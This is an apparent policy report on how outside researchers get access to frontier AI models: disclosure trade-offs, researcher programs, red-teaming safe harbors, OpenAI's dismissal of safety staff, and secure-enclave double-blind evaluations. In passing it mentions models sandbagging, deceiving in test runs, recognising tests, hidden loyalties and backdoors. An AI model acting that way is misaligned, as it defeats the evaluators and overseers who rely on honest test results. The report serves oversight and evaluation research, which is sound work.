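| Incident counts and the share of activity monitored | Very little, unless the lab says where the gaps are | Low |
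| Token budget and grading rules of a safety test | Almost nothing | Very low |

Even one compute figure can be useful to a competitor, so compute doesn't rank last. When McCandlish revealed an upper limit on compute for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, any rival that needed more for a similar model learned that better methods existed and were worth looking for.

The items near the bottom are among the most useful to independent researchers. For example, a token budget can determine whether a test result is reassuring, and a competitor could gain little from knowing the budget.

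### Does the harm outweigh the lost research?

The best general argument for caution is that a lab can publish a withheld fact later but can't take back a published one. This argument is strongest when a mistake would be severe, as with publishing model weights.

A lab is poorly placed to judge the harm done by withholding technical details. It can see a competitor catch up after it publishes a training recipe, but nobody can list the studies that outsiders would have done with a recipe it withheld. The lab also bears most of the commercial cost of disclosure while everyone shares the benefit, so even an honest lab would tend to withhold too much.

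The perplexity figures are a small test of this. OpenAI published them although it expected them to help competitors, and these few numbers led to a lot of outside research. Within two weeks, outsiders had used them to study the speed-up in OpenAI's pre-training and to find weaknesses in its proposed limit, and Anthropic had published its own figures in return. It is too early to know what competitors gained.

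#### Delay

A lab could publish a detail once that detail has lost most of its commercial value. Even open models trail closed ones by only months, so rivals have probably overtaken a model within a year of its release and would gain little from learning its size. Training methods may stay valuable for longer, because a lab reuses them in newer models.

How much delay hurts outsiders depends on the question they are trying to answer. A historical study of how compute relates to ability can wait a year, but a warning about a model that people are using has to come sooner. OpenAI's incident log from June 2026, for example, would have been most useful before the attack on Hugging Face in July.

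Short delays in publication make sense for flaws that attackers could exploit. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Such a delay needs a fixed end, because otherwise a company could keep an embarrassing finding private for as long as it said the repair was unfinished.

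#### Combined totals

Several labs could give their figures to a trusted body that publishes only the total. This protects each lab but hides the differences between labs, which researchers often care about. If four labs report 100 serious incidents between them, each may have had 25, or one may have had 97. The total would show a trend across the industry, provided the same labs took part each year and counted incidents the same way.

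#### Ranges and ratios

A lab could also publish a range instead of an exact figure. Suppose it used 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train model A and 6 × 10²⁵ to train its successor, model B. The table shows what outsiders would learn from different ways of reporting these figures.

| How the lab reports compute | Model A | Model B | Increase from A to B | Above the EU's 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figures | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 4 times | Yes, both |
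| Ranges that span a factor of two | 1–2 × 10²⁵ | 4–8 × 10²⁵ | 2 to 8 times | Yes, both |
| Ranges that span a factor of ten | 10²⁵–10²⁶ | 10²⁵–10²⁶ | Anything from a tenth to 10 times | Yes, both |
| Ratios, with model A set to 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 times | Unknown |

The wide ranges are enough to show which laws apply, but not whether the newer model used more compute. An outsider could use the ratio of the two models' compute to separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods, without learning how much compute the lab had.

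Publishing both the range that two figures fall in and the ratio between them would reveal more than publishing either alone. If A and B are both between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, and B is four times A, then A must be between 10²⁵ and 2.5 × 10²⁵. Competitors can do this calculation too, so a lab has to consider its disclosures together. This is a reason to choose carefully which figures to publish, but many labs publish none.

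### Total research transparency

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, proposed *Plan A*, a deal under which the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI. Its main mechanism, "total research transparency", would let anyone see nearly everything that a lab's own researchers can see, including training code, architecture designs and curves relating performance to scale. Anyone could also run the experiments that those researchers can run, including fine-tuning.

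The most radical proposal for openness matches the labs' position on the weights, which are the most dangerous item to disclose. The weights would remain secret, and even the labs' own researchers could not look at them directly. Customer data and a small amount of other sensitive information would also remain secret.

Ajeya Cotra's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) compares the proposal with the process behind METR's Frontier Risk Report, which Cotra had recently run. METR had to explain in advance why each fact it wanted to share was closely connected to the risk of misaligned AI. It therefore had to plan its argument before seeing the evidence and write questions whose relevance was immediately obvious.

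This worked for dangers that METR already had in mind. For example, it could ask whether the companies' models reasoned in a form that people can't read. But METR couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, though an open question like that might have revealed a danger nobody had thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared this approach to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of requesting the blueprints.

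Total transparency would also make rules easier to enforce. Several companies have said that they don't intend to put too much training pressure on their models' reasoning traces. Outsiders can't check such a vague promise today, and a precise legal version would be hard to write. Cotra argues that if the training runs were public, experts could see when a company broke the spirit of the promise and object. Researchers at competing labs would have the most relevant expertise and good reason to complain. Transparency would also make it much harder for a company to give its models a secret loyalty, which matters if governments and armies come to depend on those models.

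Cotra acknowledges that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. A secret project outside the deal could also copy the published methods, and labs might avoid studying embarrassing behaviour if they had to publish every result.

A lab that adopted the proposal alone would reveal its methods to rivals that kept their own secret, so the proposal is more useful as a standard of comparison than as advice to any one company. Cotra expects the world to settle for something more limited, built on outside auditors, and thinks this could achieve a lot. But Cotra warns that anything less than total transparency would make it harder to know whether people can trust these systems. METR does this kind of auditing, so Cotra has no obvious motive for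 calling it second best.

### Can selected outsiders do the checking?

Private checking has produced results that the public could not have reached on its own, such as METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report and the discovery of what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. These cases are the best evidence for the labs' third premise.

One weakness is that the few people who see the evidence can't discuss it freely. For months, only a small group within METR could talk about all the information behind the Frontier Risk Report. Cotra writes that when METR could finally consult more of its peers, they raised many new considerations. An earlier exercise involved a single METR employee, who spent three weeks hiding how it was going from his manager. Readers with different backgrounds catch many mistakes in research, but confidentiality keeps them from seeing the work until late in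 the process.

Selected outsiders also depend on the lab's employees, who know which records exist and which questions an evaluator has failed to ask. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely employees could help.

#### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the beginning of October. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, with Korbak as METR's technical contact, and that Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, and the company replied the next day.

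OpenAI says an investigation found a pattern of misconduct in which the three broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It denies that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It released an internal memo in which a research leader praised their contributions to safety and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI also said that it agreed with the letter's recommendations, that it remained committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and that its work required "a high degree of trust".

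The researchers say these reasons were a pretext, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini. Korbak says talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that the problem was how he had done it. Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, but that he never shared its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which it had given her for recruiting and failed to remove when she asked. All three deny leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

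Both accounts could be largely true. The letter describes OpenAI's internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation as "being developed in real time", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Someone working closely with evaluators under changing rules could easily have broken a rule while believing they were following it. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened, because OpenAI has not identified the policies it says the three violated or the information it says they mishandled.

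The dismissals therefore don't prove that OpenAI punishes staff for helping evaluators. Wang's case, even as she tells it, was not about evaluators. The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, but so far OpenAI hasn't done so. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists METR among four organisations that OpenAI chose in November for a new programme of assessments inside the company.

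The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. An engineer who gets a question from METR now knows that two colleagues who dealt with outside groups lost their jobs, and that both say they were told this contact was the reason. The engineer doesn't know what they did wrong, if anything, so it is safest to say as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing clear rules on what employees may tell an evaluator, without discussing the three cases.

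OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired two researchers for alleged leaks (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). One of the researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said the supposed leak contained nothing confidential and that the real trouble began when he sent the board a memo about poor security. Mowshowitz stresses in *OpenAI #8* that this is only Aschenbrenner's side of the story.

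The new assessment programme leaves OpenAI with some control over conversations between its employees and outside assessors. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research's assessors, the company must be involved before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work.

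## Structured access and researcher programs

A lab that won't publish a model can still let outsiders use it under conditions. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this arrangement and defined it as "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". The developer designs the interaction to prevent people from using the system to do harm, or from modifying or copying it to get around the restrictions.

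Developers enforce this partly with use controls, which limit who may use a model and for what. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from the training data, or vet customers and turn away anyone who wants diagnoses. Other controls stop people from modifying or reproducing the model, for instance by retraining it to remove its restrictions. Both kinds of control are easier to enforce when the model stays on the developer's computers. Shevlane's early example is GPT-3, which approved users could reach only through OpenAI's website and API.

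Shevlane preferred structured access to publishing part of a model, because a model is a tool as well as a piece of information. Microsoft researchers had tried partial release with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code could run the full model, and the rest couldn't use it at all. Structured access also lets a developer withdraw the model from a user by closing their account, which isn't possible once the user has the file.

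Structured access suits customers better than it suits safety researchers, who often need to modify models in ways the controls prevent, such as fine-tuning away a model's refusals to see what it can do. Shevlane thought blanket secrecy would usually be unnecessary, and suggested that developers let academics run interpretability tests on a private model without handing it over.

### What an ordinary API leaves out

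In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) investigated which kinds of model access safety research needs. They collected 66 papers, starting with safety work from five organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and adding papers that cited it. They recorded how each team had accessed the models it studied, then interviewed 12 researchers.

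Of the 37 papers from private firms, 26 studied only models that the researchers' own organisations had built, compared with one of the 18 academic papers. None of the 44 papers on alignment or interpretability relied on an API alone. APIs were most useful for evaluations, because a researcher can learn a lot about a model's behaviour by sending it prompts.

The sample probably overstates how much of the field works inside labs, since it started from the labs' own publications. It also can't include studies that nobody did for lack of access, though the interviews help fill this gap. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access largely determined which projects they took on. Eight complained that APIs came with too little information about the models. Bucknall and Trager describe one author who published an explanation of a model's behaviour that assumed its developer had trained it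 with human feedback. Credible sources later told the author that the assumption was wrong, which made the explanation irrelevant.

The table sets the main needs beside what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered through their APIs in August 2023, and what has changed since.

| Need | Reason | August 2023 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and sampling controls | To measure rare answers and see the full range of a model's behaviour | All three offered some sampling controls; only OpenAI showed probabilities, for up to five tokens at a time | Claude Opus 4.7 ignores three sampling settings |
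| Fine-tuning | To find abilities that a model doesn't normally show | OpenAI only, for base GPT-3 models | OpenAI added newer models but is now closing the service; Anthropic has a preview through Amazon's cloud |
| Model internals | To explain behaviour | None | Little change |
| Stable versions | To repeat a result | Some fixed versions | Labs continue to retire models |
| Information about size, data and training | To draw conclusions about causes | Almost none | OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures for pre-training loss, but not size |

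Token probabilities matter most for rare behaviour. If a model gives a probability of 0.0001 to "yes" as its next word, a researcher who can see probabilities learns this from one query, while one who can only collect answers needs about 30,000 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing "yes" at least once.

Bucknall and Trager proposed that labs build a "research API" that provides everything in the table except model internals, which they left out because internals are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature. Labs would give basic access to many researchers and more sensitive access to a trusted few, and a board independent of the lab's research could decide who gets which level of access.

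They took the labs' worries seriously. Disclosing even a model's size could give rivals a target, and someone with enough access to the activations could approximately reconstruct the weights. They therefore wanted labs to share sensitive facts only with researchers who promised not to pass them on, though they acknowledged that this could prevent those researchers from publishing results that depend on those facts. Their API would give a few more people access but disclose little to everyone else.

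### Access levels for evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice tells companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three levels of access and matches them to the Code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Each level includes everything in the one before.

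| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box access before release, including earlier checkpoints, raw reasoning traces and versions without safeguards | Fine-tuning, sampling controls and token probabilities | Activations, gradients and fine-tuning with the evaluator's own training objective |
| Information | Topics removed from the training data, the system prompt, how the safety filters work, and statements about the lab's own tests | Tool settings and detailed methods for the lab's tests | Detailed contents of the training data, and full reports and transcripts of the lab's tests |
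| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Very large gains, or a release that depends on the results |

The paper treats access, information and time as separate because more of one can't always make up for less of another. For example, an evaluator with the entire training set could still miss a backdoor that would show up in the activations. An evaluator with a thousand pages of test reports but only a week to work can't make much use of them.

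Evaluators often get less access than even the lowest level requires. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, and METR had three weeks, or 15 working days, with GPT-5.

The paper argues that labs could provide Level 2 access now, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards could probably handle the remaining risks. It counts this level as the state of the art because labs have at various times offered outsiders fine-tuning, sampling controls and token probabilities. But its examples come from 2022 and 2023, and labs have since withdrawn or restricted some of them, so they are weak evidence that labs are still willing to provide this access. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model, so Level 3 had no precedent.

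These levels are for evaluators whom a lab has agreed to work with. The Code may help a somewhat wider group after release, when monitoring rules mean signatories must give external evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with those models' reasoning traces. How much this helps independent researchers depends on whom the labs accept as evaluators.

### What independent researchers can apply for

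Most programs open to independent researchers provide API credits, a prepaid allowance for using models already on sale. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits for research on safety and AI's effects on society. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must be currently affiliated with a university or research organisation, or work for a nonprofit that does research. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives free credits for safety and alignment research, but excludes unreleased and experimental models. Google's Gemini Academic Program has offered academics credits and higher usage limits.

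Labs also pay some outsiders to do safety research full time. OpenAI gives its Safety Fellowship fellows a monthly stipend, computing support, mentors and API credits, but no access to internal systems. The pilot runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, and each fellow must produce a paper, benchmark or dataset. Anthropic launched a similar six-month fellowship with 10 to 15 places.

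The labs' largest programs are for scientists who use AI in their research, rather than people who study AI. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that the first 10,000 academics were to receive a year of service roughly equal to a $200-a-month subscription, with the rest following through 2027. Anthropic opened 10,000 free or discounted places for scientists.

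| Program | Who it is for | What they receive | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers on safety and social effects | Up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year | Not stated |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Outside safety researchers | Stipend, computing, mentor, credits | One pilot group |
| OpenAI's free ChatGPT for academics | Scientists and other scholars | A year's subscription | 10,000, rising to 100,000 |
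| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Safety and alignment researchers | Credits | Not stated, but "high-volume" |
| Anthropic Fellows Program, at launch | Safety researchers, including beginners | Funding and a mentor for six months | 10–15 |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Scientists, especially in biology | Up to $20,000 in credits for six months | Not stated |
| Anthropic's subscriptions for scientists | Scientists | A free or discounted year | 10,000 at first |

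#### How far $1,000 goes

For a researcher who wants to ask a model a few thousand short questions, $1,000 may be plenty. It is much less useful for testing agents. Suppose that one run of a long task costs $5. The grant then pays for 200 runs, about a quarter of the 789 runs in which METR looked for sandbagging by GPT-5. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, the chance of seeing this at least once in 200 runs is

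1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18%

With the $20,000 that Anthropic offers scientists, the chance would be 98%.

The grants also arrive slowly. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants usually wait another four to six weeks. Someone who applies in October to study a new model will probably start in January.

OpenAI's suggested research topics include how its models work "mechanistically" and whether researchers can extract knowledge hidden inside them. But its credits pay only for its public models, whose internals researchers can't inspect. Researchers studying these topics will make more progress with an open-weight model, which they can use without OpenAI's credits.

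#### Who gets deeper access

Anthropic reserves unreleased models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". According to its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, it has given selected researchers access since 2022, before Claude went on sale. The British and American government institutes have also received several versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety filters, with details of how they worked and where they had failed.

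OpenAI says it gives even contracted evaluators public or nearly finished models by default, and provides more access when a test requires it. For GPT-5, it invited outside experts to try their own biological scenarios on a version that answers any request. The experts then rated how much the answers would help a novice. OpenAI also tested how dangerous its open-weight gpt-oss models could become if someone fine-tuned them for harm. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat these experiments, so OpenAI gave reviewers its methods and results instead. It changed the procedure in response to the reviewers' recommendations.

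That review is a good example of selected access improving a safety test. It was also unusual in that OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. This let readers judge OpenAI's response to the criticism, though not the evidence the reviewers had seen.

NPR reports that OpenAI admitted four organisations as "embedded assessors" in November 2026. Independent researchers have no comparable route. If a lab releases a model only to selected partners, credits for its public models don't give outsiders access to it, so they must persuade the lab or one of its partners to grant it.

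Researchers who accept deeper access have less freedom to publish. OpenAI's contracts require the company's approval to publish, as METR found, although in one contract excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years for anything that isn't a trade secret. OpenAI's description of its credits program mentions no approval of papers, but researchers who receive credits work on public models, so they have less to publish about.

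### Bans and the safe harbor proposal

To measure how often a model helps with dangerous requests, a researcher has to send it dangerous requests. The lab's automated systems may treat this as misuse, especially if the testing is thorough.

Joining a researcher program doesn't solve this. Under the rules of Anthropic's science program, red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, get no exemption from the company's usage policy. Anthropic acts whenever the share of an organisation's prompts that violate the policy passes a threshold. In its FAQ, OpenAI tells researchers who think it banned their accounts because of their research that they must follow the same rules as everyone else, and can appeal if they think OpenAI has made a mistake.

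In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that labs promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow the usual rules for reporting flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. They call the first promise a legal safe harbor and the second a technical safe harbor.

Criminals can also claim to be doing research, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that labs either let trusted universities or nonprofits vet researchers or set up a transparent appeals process with independent review. Vetting seems better for research already under way, because an appeal comes after the account has closed and the experiment has stopped. But vetting would favour people at well-known institutions unless the vetting body made an effort to include others.

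OpenAI's existing appeals fall well short of this, since the company decides whether its own ban was justified. This matters most when the research embarrasses the lab. If a lab closes a researcher's account after they publish a critical paper, the researcher can't tell whether the paper contributed to the decision, and other researchers may become more cautious even if it didn't.

A safe harbor would let researchers use the access they already have without fear of losing it, but it wouldn't give anyone new information about a model. It would require very little of a lab beyond vetting.

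### Models that change or disappear

Suppose a researcher finds deception in 40 of 1,000 runs in March, and another team finds it in only 15 of 1,000 in June. Chance alone would almost never produce such a large difference. The lab may have changed the model, or the second team may have set up the test differently. If the March version is still available, the second team can find out by running both versions in the same setup. If it isn't, nobody outside the lab can determine what caused the difference.

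In March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw Codex, then a model for writing code, within days. Kapoor and Narayanan objected in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023) that about a hundred papers had used it. OpenAI then kept Codex available through its Researcher Access Program, a benefit that a lab could extend to every model it retires.

Bucknall and Trager recommend that labs keep old models in a research API after newer ones come out. *Expanding External Access* adds that stable access makes it harder for a developer to report only its best runs, because other people can repeat the test. A lab would have to pay for the hardware, and an old model might have security flaws that its successor doesn't. Both problems are smaller if only researchers can use the model, partly because a few hundred people need far less computing power than the public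 does.

Besides keeping a model's version name fixed, the lab has to leave the filters and hidden instructions around the model unchanged, or at least announce any changes. Otherwise the same weights can give different answers, and researchers may think the model itself has changed.

### Which information comes back

The table compares what researchers get from credits with what they would get from the two proposals. "Nothing" means nothing beyond what an ordinary customer can learn.

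| What labs withhold | API credits | Bucknall and Trager's research API | Level 3 access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and weights | Nothing | The model's size and fine-tuning, but not its internals | Activations and gradients, while the weights stay with the lab |
| Training data | Nothing | Information about the datasets | A detailed breakdown, and how the lab selected and filtered the data |
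| Training compute | Nothing | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| Evaluation setups and reasoning traces | Money to run one's own tests | Token probabilities and sampling controls for those tests | Raw traces, and full reports and transcripts of the lab's tests |
| Records of training and internal use | Nothing | Older models, but not training records | Earlier checkpoints, but not logs of incidents |

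Credits therefore help researchers whose main problem is money. They fund tests of how public models behave, which can reveal serious faults, but researchers who could afford those tests could already run them without secret information.

Level 3 would restore much more, but only to the evaluator. An evaluator that finds the answers to a safety test in a lab's training data can tell the public only if the agreement allows it.

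Neither proposal includes access to training compute figures, perhaps because both focus on testing a finished model. But evaluators need these figures to judge whether a new model's abilities are surprising. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the model's abilities fit the trend in effective training compute. METR could not have checked this even with Level 3 access.

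## Secure enclaves

With structured access, one side still has to expose its secrets. If an evaluator sends test questions through a lab's API, the lab's computers receive them as plain text, and the questions could end up in the next model's training data. The lab can promise not to log the questions, but the evaluator has to trust the lab to keep its word and to avoid accidents. If the lab hands over the weights instead, the evaluator could leak them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs something that the other wants to keep private.

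A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer where a program can work on data that nobody outside can read, not even the computer's owner. The lab puts in its model, the evaluator puts in its questions, and only the agreed results come out.

### How an enclave works

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how secure enclaves work. A manufacturer such as Intel or AMD burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate so anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a technician who removed the memory would find only scrambled data.

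Encryption hides the data, but the evaluator also needs to know what the enclave's software will do with it. Attestation addresses this by having the chip sign a report on the software that is running. As each layer of software loads, the system calculates its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The evaluator can build the same software from public source code, calculate its hashes and compare them with the report. If they match, the enclave is running the code that the evaluator has read. The report also includes a number that the evaluator has just chosen, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

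An evaluation takes six steps:

1. The lab and the evaluator agree on what to test. Each can give the other a mock version of its model or questions, so that both can write code that fits together.
2. One of them starts the enclave, usually on a rented machine. That party can switch the enclave off but can't look inside.
3. Both check the attestation report.
4. The lab sends in its encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator sends in its encrypted questions and scoring code.
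5. Each side reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down, which erases its contents.

The review is awkward because the code may itself be secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting a lab black out parts of its code if an automatic check confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list would include matrix multiplication but not sending data over a network. The evaluator can't read the hidden code but has good reason to believe that it won't leak the questions.

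### Data rooms and cryptographic proofs

A supervised data room is an older way to show secrets to an outsider. The evaluator visits the lab, reads documents under escort and leaves without copies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* lists document rooms, escorts and staff screening among the protections that other industries routinely use. An evaluator in a data room can follow up on anything surprising, which is hard to do in an enclave. But the evaluator sees the lab's secrets, and the lab can see what interests the evaluator, so both sides still depend on trust and contracts.

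Cryptographic proofs have a narrower use, which is to verify that a particular model produced a particular output. The lab attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each answer, and anyone can check it without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer. Existing systems take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that the speed gap has narrowed over the past two years and that real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible.

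Other checks need less computation but give weaker guarantees. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) presents one that was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model. A third party could also rerun some of the queries and compare the answers. The comparison isn't straightforward, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results.

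Anthropic has built a prototype of this kind of check for its own use. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* included a project on "provable inference", and in October 2026 the company reported that the prototype runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began to sign all its internal token traffic, which caught one rare, harmless fault. The company now calls the project "inference verification" because it thinks the old name suggested only one of several ways to be sure of a model's outputs.

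Such a check helps a lab notice tampering, for example by an employee. The roadmap does not mention letting outsiders check the signatures. If independent researchers could check them, they could tell whether a lab had changed a model's weights between two experiments.

### The trials so far

Four trials have tested whether outsiders can evaluate language models running in enclaves. The table draws on *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, for the 2024 trial), *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) and *Double Blind Evals*.

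| Trial | Model | Test and hardware | Time or cost | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, 2024 | GPT-2, as a stand-in for Anthropic's own models | Five rows of a biology dataset, on an H100 chip | 28 minutes, mostly for people to agree on the code | None reported |
| University of Cambridge, 2025 | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, on ordinary processors | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on a graphics chip | 51.4% on a general knowledge test |
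| Pour Demain and Tinfoil, 2026 | GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters | Interpretability tools, on eight H200 chips | 33% slower than the same tools outside an enclave | Not applicable |
| Google DeepMind, OpenMined, AVERI, MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed model | Two secret sets of prompts, on one H100 chip | Not reported | None reported |

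The 2024 trial took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that. OpenMined, a nonprofit, manages the approvals with software called PySyft. Neither side had a real secret at stake, and the researcher could see the model's whole architecture. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial therefore missed its main goal.

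The Cambridge trial looks expensive mainly because its enclaves couldn't use graphics chips. Running the same processors without an enclave cost $2.61 per 100,000 tokens, so the enclave roughly doubled the price. The headline figure from Schnabl and colleagues, 21.7 times the cost of a graphics chip, is for processors without an enclave. By their prices, processors with an enclave cost about 48 times as much as the chip. The enclave hardly affected accuracy, which was 52.6% on the same processors without it.

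They also designed a public log, which could help people who have no contract with the lab. The enclave publishes a signed record that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. If the lab also serves its customers from an enclave, any customer can check that they are using the model that was tested.

#### Looking inside a large model

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tried something harder than a fixed test by running interpretability tools that copy a model's activations while the model works. According to Tinfoil, which provided the enclave and has an interest in selling the technology, the enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by about 7% in ordinary use and 33% with the tools running. The slowdown grew because the tools turn off a shortcut that lets the graphics chip replay a recorded series of operations. The main processor then has to send the instructions one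 at a time, and the enclave encrypts that traffic.

That percentage leaves out the time added by the tools themselves. In the one set of tests for which McCann-Sayles and Verma give times, a task took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tools and 2.168 seconds with the tools inside an enclave. Most of the delay therefore came from the tools rather than the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect better-designed tools to remove part of it.

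#### The first closed model

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the Google trial as the first to protect both a company's real model and an evaluator's real questions. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. The prompts came from a reserve that MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation, had never shown to any model. Singapore's institute used its own prompts, meant to draw out content harmful in Singapore.

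Google calls Flash-Lite "frontier class", but the model ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. If all the weights were on that chip at one byte each, the model has fewer than 80 billion parameters. The trial is therefore little evidence of whether an enclave could hold Google's largest models. It also gave outsiders a clue to the size of a closed model.

The setup fell short of the design in several ways. Google judged that rewriting the model's software with only open-source parts was too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code, and the automatic check didn't cover the rest either. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, and the attestation depends on Google's own services to sign and verify the report.

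Normally, a cloud provider and a chip manufacturer would have to work together to break an enclave's secrecy. In this trial, the cloud provider also owned the model. The arrangement still makes an accidental leak much less likely, because the questions don't pass through Google's ordinary logs in readable form, but it offers less protection against a company determined to cheat.

Trask and colleagues published neither the scores nor the number of prompts, so independent researchers learned that the method works but learned nothing about Gemini's safety. More trials are likely, since NIST, the American standards agency, plans to run evaluations with OpenMined's software.

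### A fixed test and an open-ended search

Enclaves suit a fixed, secret test. Both sides can review the code once, and the result is small. A score on 500 questions has 501 possible values, or about nine bits of information, so the lab reveals almost nothing. The evaluator can use the same questions on the next model, because the lab still hasn't seen them. The evaluator can also get more than a total score. In the Google trial, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them.

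As with any private test, though, outsiders can't check the questions for faults. In an enclave the lab can't read them either, so it can't show that a bad score came from faulty questions. The enclave also doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

Secure enclaves are poorly suited to exploring a model's internals. A researcher might notice an odd pattern in the activations and write a new program to find out which texts cause it. Both sides then have to approve that program. If each approval took 27 minutes, as in the 2024 trial, 50 experiments would need more than 22 hours of meetings. Approval might take longer when real secrets are at stake, since the trial involved none.

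The results are also much larger. Suppose that one layer of a model passes on 5,000 numbers for each token, at 16 bits per number. The activations for 1,000 tokens come to

5,000 × 16 × 1,000 = 80 million bits

compared with nine bits for the test score. A lab worried about the theft of its model would probably refuse.

The lab could release only averages, but a careful evaluator can combine those. Suppose the enclave releases the average value of one activation over 100 texts, and later the average over the same 100 texts plus one more. The value for the extra text is

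101 × (second average) − 100 × (first average)

Each request looks harmless, so the lab's reviewers have to compare every new request with all the earlier ones.

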